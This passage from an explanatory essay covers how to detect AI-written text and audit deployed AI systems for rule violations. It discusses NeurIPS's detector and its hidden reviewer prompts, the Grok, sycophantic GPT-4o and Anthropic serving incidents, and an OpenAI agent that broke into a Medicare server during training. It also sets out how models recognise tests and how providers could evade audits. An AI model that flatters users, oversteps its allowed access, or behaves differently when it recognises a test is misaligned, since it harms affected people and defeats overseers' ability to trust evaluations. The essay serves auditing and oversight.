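| Demand for evidence | From 80% to below 90% | None | 123 |

In total, NeurIPS rejected 178 papers (18.4%) and asked for evidence that another 123 (12.7%) had followed the rule. With 100-word windows, about 600 papers scored at least 50%, so the thresholds were lenient enough that roughly half of those faced neither action.

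Some figures in the post are inconsistent. The number of submissions is 969 in the text but 971 in the comparison table. More importantly, 12.7% of submissions, or about 123 papers, scored at least 90% with 100-word windows and so met the condition for automatic rejection, but the chairs list only 77 under that condition. The other 46 may appear in the second and third rows of the table, because a paper can meet several conditions, but the post doesn't explain this. It also gives 123 as the number of papers scoring between 80% and 90%, which could be a coincidence or an error. As a result, an outsider can't work out exactly why NeurIPS rejected each group.

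The extra conditions also add less evidence than they seem to. If Pangram wrongly flags a paper because of its author's style, it will probably wrongly flag that author's other papers too, so a second flagged paper is not independent evidence.

### A calculated error rate and an estimated one

ICML's organisers randomised their test themselves, so they could calculate the chance of a coincidence without knowing how any reviewer writes. NeurIPS had to rely on how often Pangram had flagged human texts in the past. Its chairs cited audits that found a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applied to their submissions, about one human paper in 969 would be falsely flagged.

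Whether the rate applies depends on how similar the audited texts were to position papers from 2026, including those edited with AI in permitted ways. Confirming a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 such papers of known origin with no false flags. The control group had 159, and the chairs report its scores only for the default windows. Their higher thresholds and smaller windows probably reduced false accusations, but nobody can calculate by how much.

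ICML's error rate does not measure how many violations the test missed, and it holds only if the organisers drew the phrases at random.

### Objections to the detector

Pangram is a closed commercial product, so authors can't inspect how it reached a score. The chairs answered this concern with their own tests and the comparison between venues. They acknowledged that ten passages are a small sample and said they had set conservative thresholds to minimise false positives.

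Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* reports a debate over whether the chairs used circular reasoning by letting a high score discredit an author's declaration, then treating the mismatch as grounds for rejection. This concern applies most clearly to the 22 papers in the third row. If Pangram wrongly gives a paper a score of 60%, an author who truthfully declares no AI use is rejected, while one with the same score who admits to copy-editing with AI may stay in.

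The demand for evidence placed the burden of proof on authors, who had until 15 June to supply an online version history showing the paper before AI edited it, after the most substantial AI edits, and as submitted. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The original rule had asked authors to declare their AI use but had not asked them to keep drafts. An author who had used no AI would have no AI edits to show, though the chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence.

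The chairs replied that responsible and irresponsible users are often indistinguishable, and that the research community shouldn't bear the burden of separating them. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, makes the related point that what usually matters is who controlled the ideas, which is a different question from who wrote the words. NeurIPS does not appear to have published the outcome of the appeals.

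### Objections to hidden instructions

NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026, to enforce a ban on uploading the papers to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that several reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that peer review depends on.

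The instructions can also harm innocent people. Auer found one after converting a paper from PDF to Word, and initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. His suspicion was reasonable, since some authors do hide instructions to get favourable reviews, which ICML treats as abuse and can punish by rejecting their papers. He withdrew the accusation after finding another instruction in a second paper. NeurIPS said it was telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise individual papers, but it could tell only those who came forward. ICML's error rate of 0.0001 doesn't include false accusations against authors.

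Nihar Shah, who co-developed the method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it. He said people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated reviews without any effort. Several respondents to the survey by Kim and colleagues also praised the method, but argued that it was "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it. The survey included many complaints about excessive workloads, which respondents gave as a reason for using AI when they shouldn't have.

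Shah said that he had shared the method with NeurIPS, but the conference may not have varied the planted phrases between papers, as ICML's calculation requires. Sara Atito, a researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. The planted phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. If NeurIPS used the same few phrases throughout, the organisers would have to estimate from human reviews how often people use them. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the instructions less effective.

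## From an alarm to a finding that a rule was broken

ICML and NeurIPS only had to decide whether a model had written a text. When an alarm concerns a deployed system, the investigator must also find out what changed, because a breach by the provider and a change in its customers can trigger the same alarm.

### Narrowing down the cause

A violation rate can rise because the provider installed new weights, edited the system prompt or introduced a fault in the software that serves the model. It can also rise while the system stays the same, if different people start using it or the grader changes. If the system searches the web, new web pages can also raise the rate. For example, Simon Willison (2025), a programmer, quotes xAI's explanation that its Grok 4 model, which has no surname, searched the internet when users asked for one and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

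An auditor can test for most of these causes without the provider's help.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed grader | Score the stored replies again | The old replies get different scores |
| Different mix of users | Send the stored prompts again | The violation rate on these prompts is the same as before |
| New web pages | Repeat the prompts with web search off | The change disappears |
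| Changed system prompt | Compare the chatbot with the same model reached through the API | Only the chatbot has changed |
| Serving fault | Compare several companies that host the same model | Only some hosts show the change, or it comes and goes |
| New weights | Run a model-change test on every host | All hosts have changed |

None of these results is conclusive. A provider that edits its system prompt everywhere at once may appear to have installed new weights, and two causes can overlap. The provider can narrow down the cause by undoing its recent changes one at a time until the behaviour returns to normal.

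### When the users change

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's traffic comes from a group with a violation rate of 2%, and the rate for everyone else is 0.1%. The overall rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or 0.195%. If the group grows to 10% of traffic, the overall rate becomes 0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.1%, or 0.29%. The overall rate has risen by about 49%, although the model treats both groups as before.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. With 100,000 replies from each period, the auditor would expect 195 violations before and 290 after. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The auditor could then be confident that the rate rose, but still couldn't conclude that the model got worse.

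To separate the two explanations, the auditor can split the change in the overall rate into two sums:

$$\text{change} = \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,r_k + \sum_k w'_k\,(r'_k - r_k)$$

Here $w_k$ and $r_k$ are group *k*'s old share of traffic and old violation rate, and $w'_k$ and $r'_k$ are the new ones. The first sum is the effect of the new mix of users, and the second is the effect of any change in the model's behaviour. In the example, the first sum is 0.095 percentage points, which is the whole rise, and the second is zero.

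A change in the mix of traffic can also hide a real rise in violation rates. Suppose the group shrinks from 10% of traffic to 5% while an update raises its violation rate from 2% to 3% and the rate for all other traffic from 0.1% to 0.15%. The overall rate stays at 0.29%, so a monitor that tracks only the total would raise no alarm.

The calculation works only for groups that somebody has defined. A rise caused by the users does not breach the provider's duty to keep serving the approved version, but it counts against the provider if the rule limits how often the system does harm in use.

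### Grok's altered instructions

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X. Grok then began to bring up the largely unsupported claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to unrelated questions. Users noticed first, and many posted screenshots the same day, CNBC Africa reports. The problem lasted a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

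xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, blamed an unauthorised change that had circumvented the company's review process. Tests before release can't catch a change that skips the release process. xAI also promised a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems miss, which suggests that those systems had missed these.

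Grok's replies to users included the claim that a "rogue employee" had edited its prompts. An investigator shouldn't treat that claim as evidence, because a chatbot can generate a plausible explanation without any record of who edited its prompts. xAI did not name anyone or give technical details of the change.

On 7 July 2025, an update to other software in the Grok system added outdated instructions to the chatbot's prompt, and the chatbot began posting antisemitic messages. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI noticed the posts the next morning and switched the chatbot off that afternoon.

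*Groks instructies*, a repost of xAI's full statement, describes how the company usually tests each new language model. xAI evaluates the model alone, then connects it to the chatbot and tests the two together, including the chatbot's special system prompt. The harmful update came from elsewhere in the software, which may explain why these tests didn't catch it. Other services that used Grok models were unaffected, which is good evidence against a fault in the models' weights.

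To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see which part matters. It identified three lines in the added instructions that told the chatbot not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. The second line made the chatbot more likely to join in when a thread was hateful, even though the instruction sounds harmless.

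That month, US legislators cited the posts as evidence in the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). They pointed out that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, and accused xAI of failing to take reasonable measures. The count is strong evidence that the chatbot produced hateful content, but the legislators didn't give the total number of replies, which is needed to calculate a violation rate. The count also doesn't show what caused the posts. The letter mentions a 4 July announcement that Grok had improved significantly, whereas xAI traced the posts to an update made three days later.

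### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

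OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discourage it. The user trial measured something close to the opposite of what the guidelines required, since people may well prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

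In its early assessment of the cause, OpenAI pointed to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. When changes combine in this way, undoing them one at a time may not reveal a single cause.

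An outside auditor would have found the episode confusing. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes lacked detail. An auditor who collected replies from Wednesday to the following Wednesday could have received them from the old model, the new model, the new model with an emergency system prompt, and then the old model again. Comparing only the replies from the two Wednesdays would have revealed no change.

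### Anthropic's serving faults

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. At first, the company couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. After the complaints became more frequent, it opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults in the software that served the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains the faults.

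Starting on 5 August, one fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

Another fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain a Thai word. The last fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. It came from a bug in the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the processor.

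Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and still completes the task. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because it depended on batch size and even on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

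An outside auditor would probably have missed the first fault in its early weeks. With 0.8% of requests affected, a sample of 100 independent requests has a 45% chance of containing no affected reply. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so 100 messages in a single conversation would have been even less informative.

The auditor's chance of detecting the misrouting would also have depended on the host. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Misrouting detected on Anthropic's own service might have resembled partial substitution by a provider trying to save money. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load, but an outsider would need its internal records to check this.

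### The agent that opened Medicare files

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then found a way to make the Medicare server run its commands. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

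The breach took place during OpenAI's own training and evaluation, but the company found it only by searching old records after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. The agency's staff opened the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

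At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have learned of the breach on its own, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An auditor who read only the agent's final answer might have found accurate statistics about medicines. The evidence was in the record of the agent's actions. OpenAI's review of such records covers about 50 petabytes and costs more than $500,000 a day.

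Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during training and tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring allowed the company to alert New South Wales to a later incident within 48 hours. The Australian government is still considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law.

### How often a flag is right

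Once the investigator has a suspected violation, the reliability of the flag depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that really are violations. If this share is *π*, the detector's sensitivity is *s* and its false positive rate is *q*, the probability that a flagged case is a violation is

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to a million cases, using a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

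| Share of cases that are violations | Violations flagged | Innocent cases flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

The detector is equally accurate in all three rows. But when violations are very rare, it flags more innocent cases than real violations, because there are so many more innocent cases.

Civil courts in common-law countries generally decide on the balance of probabilities, so a claim must be more likely true than not. A flag from this detector meets that standard on its own only if at least 0.11% of cases are violations. For a flag to be right 95% of the time, about 2.1% of cases must be violations.

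Investigators rarely know the base rate, but they do know what share of cases the detector flagged. Dividing the false positive rate by this share gives an upper limit on the proportion of flags that are wrong. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, at most 1% of flags are wrong if the detector flags 10% of essays, but up to 91% could be wrong if it flags only 0.11%.

Other evidence can strengthen a case that rests on a weak flag. A flag from this detector multiplies the odds of a violation by *s*/*q*, or 900. If one case in 10,000 is a violation, the odds rise from 1:9,999 to about 1:11. Suppose the accused also can't produce any drafts, and the same is true of 90% of violators and 30% of innocent people. The odds then triple, but the probability of a violation is still only about 21%. This calculation assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent. A teacher who first suspects an essay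 because it sounds like a chatbot, then confirms the suspicion with a detector, may be counting the same feature twice.

Alarms from tests for a changed model need the same caution. Suppose 1% of endpoints have changed, and a test has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. Only 14% of its alarms are correct. An auditor can easily repeat the test with fresh replies, and if both tests raise an alarm, the probability of a real change is about 72%. Repetition helps because the random variation in the second set of replies is independent of the first. Running a detector again on the same essay doesn't help, since a style that caused one false alarm will usually cause another.

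### Accurate detection of the wrong thing

Even a perfect detector can lead to bad decisions if it measures something other than what the people who made the rule care about. Jessica Hullman shows this with a simple model of a conference that rejects every paper its detector flags as AI-written.

In her model, type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing themselves. Type B authors leave much of the thinking and writing to AI. Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. The conference wants to reject papers by type B authors only. Its detector flags nearly all papers by types B and C, and almost none by type A, so the probability that a flagged paper comes from a type B author is

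$$P(B \mid \text{flag}) \approx \frac{p_B}{p_B + p_C}$$

where $p_B$ and $p_C$ are the shares of papers from each type. Hullman assumes 40% for type A, 40% for type B and 20% for type C. The probability is then 40/60, or two-thirds, so a third of the flagged papers contain the authors' own ideas. Making the detector more accurate wouldn't change this, because it already identifies AI writing almost perfectly.

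Whether to reject the flagged papers depends on the cost of each mistake. If rejecting an acceptable paper costs $c_{FP}$ and accepting an unacceptable one costs $c_{FN}$, rejection is the better choice when

$$P(B \mid \text{flag}) > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

Hullman treats a wrongful rejection as twice as bad as a wrongful acceptance, which also gives a threshold of two-thirds. Accepting and rejecting are therefore equally justified, and small changes in the assumptions can change which is better. If type C authors write 25% of papers and type A authors 35%, the probability falls to 62%, and a flag alone no longer justifies rejection. A flag alone is also not enough if a wrongful rejection is three times as bad, because the threshold rises to 75%.

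Hullman chose these shares for illustration and says she doesn't know the real ones, though she suggests the chairs of recent conferences may have estimates. She also leaves out people who take their ideas from AI but write the text themselves, and the effort authors may put into avoiding typical AI phrases instead of improving their research. One reader objected that the harm done by a mistake varies from paper to paper. Hullman still doubts that discouraging AI writing currently harms science as much as the large number of questionable AI-generated papers does.

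The model gives more reason to doubt some rules than to doubt particular findings that a rule was broken. NeurIPS required people to write their position papers substantially themselves, so a type C author broke the rule even if every idea was original. A chair who rejects that paper has correctly found a breach, although the rejection may not improve the conference's quality. If the rule instead banned papers without original ideas, the same flag would be poor evidence of a breach.

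### What a fair finding needs

An investigator should fix the threshold, the detector's version and the texts to examine before seeing any scores, because trying several tests and reporting whichever gives an alarm makes a false accusation more likely.

The threshold should also depend on what action the investigator is considering, and Hullman's formula applies here too. If punishing an innocent person is 19 times as bad as letting a violator go, the investigator should be at least 95% sure before imposing a penalty. But if an unnecessary request for records does only a twentieth as much harm as missing a violation, the investigator needs to be only about 5% sure to make the request, so a flag with an 8% chance of being right is enough.

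OpenAI delayed contacting the agency in the Medicare case partly because it treated these decisions alike and wanted to understand more of the facts first. Warning the agency required far less certainty than giving a final account of what the agent had done. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

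Error rates should come from texts similar in length, genre and language to those under investigation, with the same permitted use of AI. For a deployed model, the closest equivalent is a placebo comparison on the same endpoint over a period when the provider's records show no change.

However, those records can be wrong. In November 2025, OpenAI moved part of its API to new software and misconfigured it, so some events never reached customers' audit logs. A second fault disrupted the monitoring that should have caught this, and the company had no alarm for a fall in the number of logged events. According to its status report (OpenAI, 2026), the company learned of the problem only when a customer reported it, and opened an incident in February 2026. An investigator who finds no entry in a log therefore needs to check that the log was working at the time.

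A provider's account of an incident can also change. OpenAI wrote in its email to Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays a later statement from the company that lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. The company may have learned more by then, but a regulator that closed the case after the first email would have recorded a less serious breach. Services Australia was right to have its own staff confirm the vulnerability.

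Governments have also used output tests without trying to prove a breach. American officials tested Fable 5's safeguards before the government lifted export controls on the model. They were deciding whether to let it return, which did not require anyone to show that Anthropic had broken a rule. To penalise a provider based on such tests, a regulator would also have to show that customers received the same system that was tested and that the rule covered the part that failed.

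The accused party needs enough information to challenge the result, including the text or replies, the score, the threshold, the detector's version and its error rates on similar material. If disclosing a test beforehand would help people evade it, as with ICML's hidden phrases, the investigator can disclose it with the accusation. A provider should also get the chance to check the date of an alarm against its own record of updates.

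An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision and who can consider evidence other than the score. The organisation should tell people in advance which records to keep. Successful appeals can also help people estimate how often the detector is wrong, but only if the organisation publishes them. The estimate will still be too low if innocent people don't appeal or can't prove their case.

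## Systems and providers that try to evade the tests

Most of the error rates that investigators rely on are calculated on the assumption that nobody is working against the test. Three kinds of adversary can break this assumption. A user may disguise AI text as human writing. A provider may serve auditors the approved model and give customers a different one. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

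An investigator examining a disguised essay still has the text they want to judge, so collecting more evidence can help against a dishonest user. But when a provider or a model detects a test, the auditor may never see the behaviour that other users get, and collecting more evidence may not help at all.

### The most that any test can detect

The total variation distance (TV) between innocent and guilty outputs limits every test, however clever its design. An alarm is itself an event, so its probability can't differ between the two by more than the TV:

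$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false positive rate} + \text{TV}$$

If the total variation distance is 0.2, a test with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 21% of violations. Catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a distance of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on a detector's AUC, which equals the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. The curve can't rise above the limit in the formula, or above 100%, so

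$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance (TV) between a model's text and human writing is 0.2, even the best possible detector has an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of at most 0.68, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. A watermark makes detection easier by deliberately increasing this distance.

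Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to get harder as models improve, because better imitation of human writing should reduce the TV. The formula is proven, but this prediction is an assumption about future models. Nobody can measure the TV between real kinds of text directly because there are too many possible texts, so they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of tokens. The distance from human text shrank as the models grew. This is weak evidence about current chatbots, because the grouping hides most differences between texts and companies train chatbots to be helpful assistants rather than to write like people.

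A detector's results also put a lower limit on the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text. Pangram scored perfectly on plain-prompt passages in Epoch AI's tests, which means those passages were almost completely distinct from the human ones. Even its weakest result in those tests, on imitated scientific writing, implies a TV of about 0.75, before allowing for sampling error. Imitation made detection harder, as Sadasivan and colleagues predict, but detection was nearly perfect to begin with.

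### When more samples help

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that this limit is too pessimistic when the investigator has many texts from the same source. Unless the two sources are identical, the TV between collections of independent texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. If *δ* is the TV for a single text, the number of texts needed can grow as fast as 1/*δ*², so halving *δ* can quadruple that number.

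Suppose a phrase appears in 45% of people's social media posts and 55% of a bot's, and the posts are otherwise indistinguishable. The total variation distance (TV) for one post is 0.1, so a test with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of bots. With 100 posts per account, the TV rises to about 0.68. With 400, it is about 0.96, and counting the posts that contain the phrase catches about 95% of bots at the same false positive rate.

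Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news and encyclopedia passages. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when they gave it two passages from the same source instead of one. The theory predicts a rise to only about 0.81 if the scores are normally distributed and both passages are equally informative, so something else in the experiment probably contributed.

The two results are compatible. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that the pessimistic one leaves out how many texts the investigator can collect and how long they are. Which result applies depends on whether the investigator can get many independent samples known to come from one source. An auditor can query an endpoint thousands of times, but a teacher may have only one essay. The essay's sentences share a topic and an author, so each adds less evidence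 than an independent sample would. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to dependent texts and found that the investigator needs more samples as the dependence gets stronger.

More samples also don't protect an author whose normal style resembles AI writing. If a person uses the phrase in 55% of their own posts, testing 400 of those posts only makes a false accusation look more certain.

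*ARB* (2026) reports that rewriting lowered trained classifiers' accuracy on its benchmark by 12 to 13 percentage points. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) reports that, on another benchmark, two likelihood detectors flagged 91% to 94% of texts taken straight from a model but only 15% to 31% of human texts that a model had rewritten. Missing the rewritten texts is a failure only if the rule covers such texts.

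Collecting more documents can restore some of the detection power lost to paraphrasing. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) found that human and machine-paraphrased writing become distinguishable when the investigator has enough documents from the same source. Schools and publishers often already have several texts by each author. However, pooling a student's essays works best if the student used AI for all of them, since one AI essay among ten may barely change the average.

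Having a model paraphrase every text before scoring it, as an investigator might do to get around a disguise, usually destroys information. Processing human and AI texts in the same way can never increase the total variation distance (TV) between them. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), the detector Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.95 on the original texts and 0.81 when it scored five paraphrases of each one instead.

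### Violations that tests rarely trigger

Tests miss some violations because the inputs that cause them are rare. If a violation occurs on one input in 10,000, an auditor who runs 2,000 random tests has about an 82% chance of missing it. The auditor needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the rule of three.

The auditor also learns very little from the 2,000 clean tests. If the auditor initially saw a 10% chance that the model had this flaw, that estimate should only fall to about 8.3%, because a flawed model would usually have passed too.

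The problem gets worse if the inputs that cause violations are rare in tests but common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the innocent example of a self-driving car that its makers tested on data with little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. He compares two systems that behave identically except on these trigger inputs, where only one of them is unsafe. Whatever method an auditor uses to estimate the violation rate in real use, the expected error for at least one of the two systems is no smaller than

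$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Here *ε* is the share of trigger inputs in the tests, *δ* is their share in real use, and *L* is the difference between the violation rates on trigger inputs and on all others. The probability that *m* random tests contain no trigger inputs is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Suppose triggers make up one test in 10,000 but 10% of real use, and the unsafe system violates the rule on every trigger input and on no others. The true violation rate is then 0% for the safe system and 10% for the unsafe one. After 2,000 tests, the auditor's expected error is still at least two percentage points for one of them.

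Srivastava also shows that choosing each test based on earlier replies doesn't help if the triggers are scattered at random. Any 2,000 questions then have at most a 20% chance of including a trigger. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there can even be triggers that no feasible number of queries would find. These are worst cases from a single-author preprint, and many real triggers are easier to guess; for example, anyone who knows about driving would think to test a car in snow.

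### When the system recognises the test

An auditor who runs enough random tests will eventually hit a rare trigger. But no number of tests can distinguish an honest provider from one that recognises every audit request, because both answer the auditor with the approved model. The total variation distance between the two sets of replies is 0 however many the auditor collects, so the test flags the dishonest provider no more often than an honest one. After *n* tests with no violations, the usual upper limit of 3/*n* on the violation rate still holds, but only for requests that the provider recognises as tests.

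A provider can also weaken a test considerably by recognising most, but not all, audit requests. Suppose it sends 10% of ordinary requests to a cheaper model, but recognises 95% of audit requests and always answers those with the approved one. The auditor gets the cheaper model in only 0.5% of replies, a twentieth of the share that ordinary users get. Detecting the substitution takes at least 20 times as many requests, and up to about 400 times as many if the two models' replies are hard to tell apart.

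Models can often recognise tests too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and the models had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

The formula of Sadasivan and colleagues applies here with the roles reversed. The model is the detector, and the auditor wants the distribution of test transcripts to be like that of real ones. An AUC of 0.89 is possible only if the total variation distance between the two is at least 0.53, so the tests must differ considerably from ordinary use.

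Part of that difference may be unrelated to the tests. The transcripts included replies as well as requests, and which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in the real-use transcripts' scores. The real-use transcripts also came from public sources and may not resemble any provider's actual traffic.

A model that recognises a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, but this assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. How often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning gives a lower limit, because it may recognise a test without saying so.

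Recognising a test could lower a model's measured violation rate, because the model expects to be judged, or raise it, because the model concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a score for how recognisable each test is alongside its results. An auditor could then check whether the violation rate changes as the tests become harder to recognise.

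Testing more often could make evasion worse in future models that keep learning while in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that such models would also learn from the tests, so they might learn to pass them instead of becoming safer.

### Tests that resemble ordinary use

A regulator can make its tests harder to recognise by buying access like any other customer and sending unannounced requests that resemble ordinary use. A provider that can't identify these requests has to treat them like everyone else's. Realistic requests also contain fewer cues that the model could use to detect a test.

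Cheap tests are hard to disguise as ordinary use, because few customers send the single letter "x" every hour or ask the same five multiple-choice questions fifty times each. The rank-based uniformity test uses ordinary user prompts, but it requires the approved weights. A regulator could run the cheap tests often to catch accidental and openly made changes, and run fewer realistic tests to look for deception.

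Secret check queries can help when the provider already knows that an audit is under way. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers audits that compare how a model treats different groups of people, and shows that a provider may be able to hide unfairness by changing a small number of answers. It proposes adding queries that let the auditor verify the answers. Suppose 50 of an audit's 1,000 queries are checks, and the provider changes 25 answers without knowing which queries are the checks. The provider has about a 73% chance of changing the answer to at least one check and being caught. With 100 checks, the chance is about 93%.

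Examining samples of real traffic avoids the need for realistic tests. An independent body could collect conversations from users who agree to share them and examine a random sample. Because the body chooses the sample after the model has replied, neither the provider nor the model can behave better only in the sampled conversations. But users who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and any violation found this way has already affected someone.

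A compromise is to have a new model write the final reply in real past conversations, which in principle tests it on realistic requests before release. However, Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the new one, which is difficult if the family is new.

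### Verified records of what ran

A provider could also prove which model it used for its real customers. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to do this without showing customers' data to the verifier. Devices on a data centre's network cables would record the traffic and calculate a hash of each part, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the data.

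The verifier receives only the hashes, while the provider keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the provider must enter the matching data into a sealed system. The system checks the data and reveals only the facts that both sides agreed to disclose. If the provider substitutes data that makes it look better, the hashes will not match.

The provider has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check, so recognising a test doesn't help it. If it secretly runs an unapproved model for 500 requests and the verifier checks a random 1% of all requests, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 500 is about 99.3%.

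The draft relies on deterrence, which works when the probability of getting caught times the resulting cost exceeds the expected gain. If cheating would earn a provider $10 million and exposure would cost it $200 million, even a 10% chance of detection should be enough to deter it.

Cheating is harder to detect because a hash or a repeated calculation may also fail to match for innocent reasons, such as a hardware error, a bug in the checking software, or the rounding differences that gave Thinking Machines 80 versions of one answer. If the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, the agreement will collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, cheating becomes safer. The draft therefore calls for tests to find the common causes of false alarms and an agreed procedure to investigate them. Nobody has yet built the whole system, and it would miss anything that ran on hardware the verifier didn't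 know about.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues for international limits on AI development. Its *Summary* of ways to verify such limits describes a related method, in which a trusted execution environment confirms that the evaluated weights are the same as the deployed ones. This could expose a provider that submits a weaker model for testing. MIRI cautions that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

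A model that recognises tests can behave well in the evaluation and badly in use with the same approved weights, so the verifier has to examine what the model wrote as well as verify its weights. The working draft proposes recording the model's input and output text so that the sealed system can check it against rules about how people may use AI. Output tests would fit well here because they would run on random samples of real work instead of on prompts that a model might recognise.

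Researchers may one day be able to check a model's internal mechanisms instead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests monitoring whether the parts of a model that make it refuse harmful requests are still intact, but acknowledges that the tools don't exist yet. Srivastava also proposes examining a model's internals, though his method still needs samples of real use.

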